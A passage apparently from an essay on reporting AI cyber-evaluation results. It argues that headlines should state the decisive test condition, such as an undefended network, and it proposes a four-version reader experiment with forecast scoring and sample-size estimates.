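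Combining the two suggestions may work best. News headlines matched the evidence in 62 percent of cases in the group that received both, compared with 49 to 52 percent in the other three groups. The researchers did not design the trial to test the combination, so this is only tentative evidence.

A headline has room for one or two test conditions. Testers can choose those that, if reversed, would most change what a reader should do. For the April test, that was the lack of defenders. A security team might have stopped the attack altogether, whereas a smaller token budget would probably only have made success less frequent. For a test of a model with its safeguards off, it may be the lack of safeguards, especially if the public will read the result as a claim about a product they can buy.

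The condition should describe what the testers did, as in "undefended test network". A hurried writer can turn a doubt such as "may not work on defended networks" into "does not work". If there is room for a second sentence, "not tested against defenders" is better than "limitations remain".

### An experiment on AI results

People may read claims about hacking differently from claims about medicine, so researchers should test the advice on real AI results. The two-version design that Boutron and colleagues used is a good starting point. Researchers could take ten cyber evaluations, disguise the model names, and write four versions of a short news story about each evaluation.

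| Version | Headline | End of the story |
|---|---|---|
| A | Result alone | No conditions |
| B | Result alone | Full list of conditions |
| C | Result with the decisive condition | No conditions |
| D | Result with the decisive condition | Full list of conditions |

Each participant would read one story. Comparing A with B would show the effect of an ordinary disclosure statement, and comparing B with C would show whether stating one condition in the headline works better than listing them all at the end.

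Some questions should have known answers, such as whether anyone was defending the network. Participants may remember a condition without taking it into account, so they should also make a forecast. They would estimate the chance that the same model succeeded in a second test, which the researchers have already run under different conditions but not published. Each forecast's score would be the square of its error, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80 percent chance would score 0.04 (0.2²) if the model succeeded and 0.64 (0.8²) if it failed.

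About half of the second tests should be successes. If most were failures, a version that only made readers more sceptical would appear to improve their judgement. An even split would separate understanding from caution, which the medical trials could not do because their main question had no correct answer.

The experiment would need more people than the medical trials. Boutron and colleagues planned to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which takes about 266 participants for two versions. Detecting half that difference with the same reliability takes about 525 participants per version. Boutron and colleagues also added 10 percent because many participants would read the same story, and doing the same here brings the total for four versions to about 2,300. Security staff and company managers should form separate samples of similar size, since a list of conditions might help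 only people who know what a token budget is.

A second stage could test whether journalists include the conditions in their stories. Working journalists would receive an announcement with the decisive condition either in its headline or near the end, and write a headline and a short story from it. Coders who did not know which version each journalist had received would record whether the journalist included the condition, and new readers would answer the same questions about the finished stories. Journalists who know they are in a study will probably take more care than they would on deadline, so the experiment would tend to overstate how often journalists include the condition.
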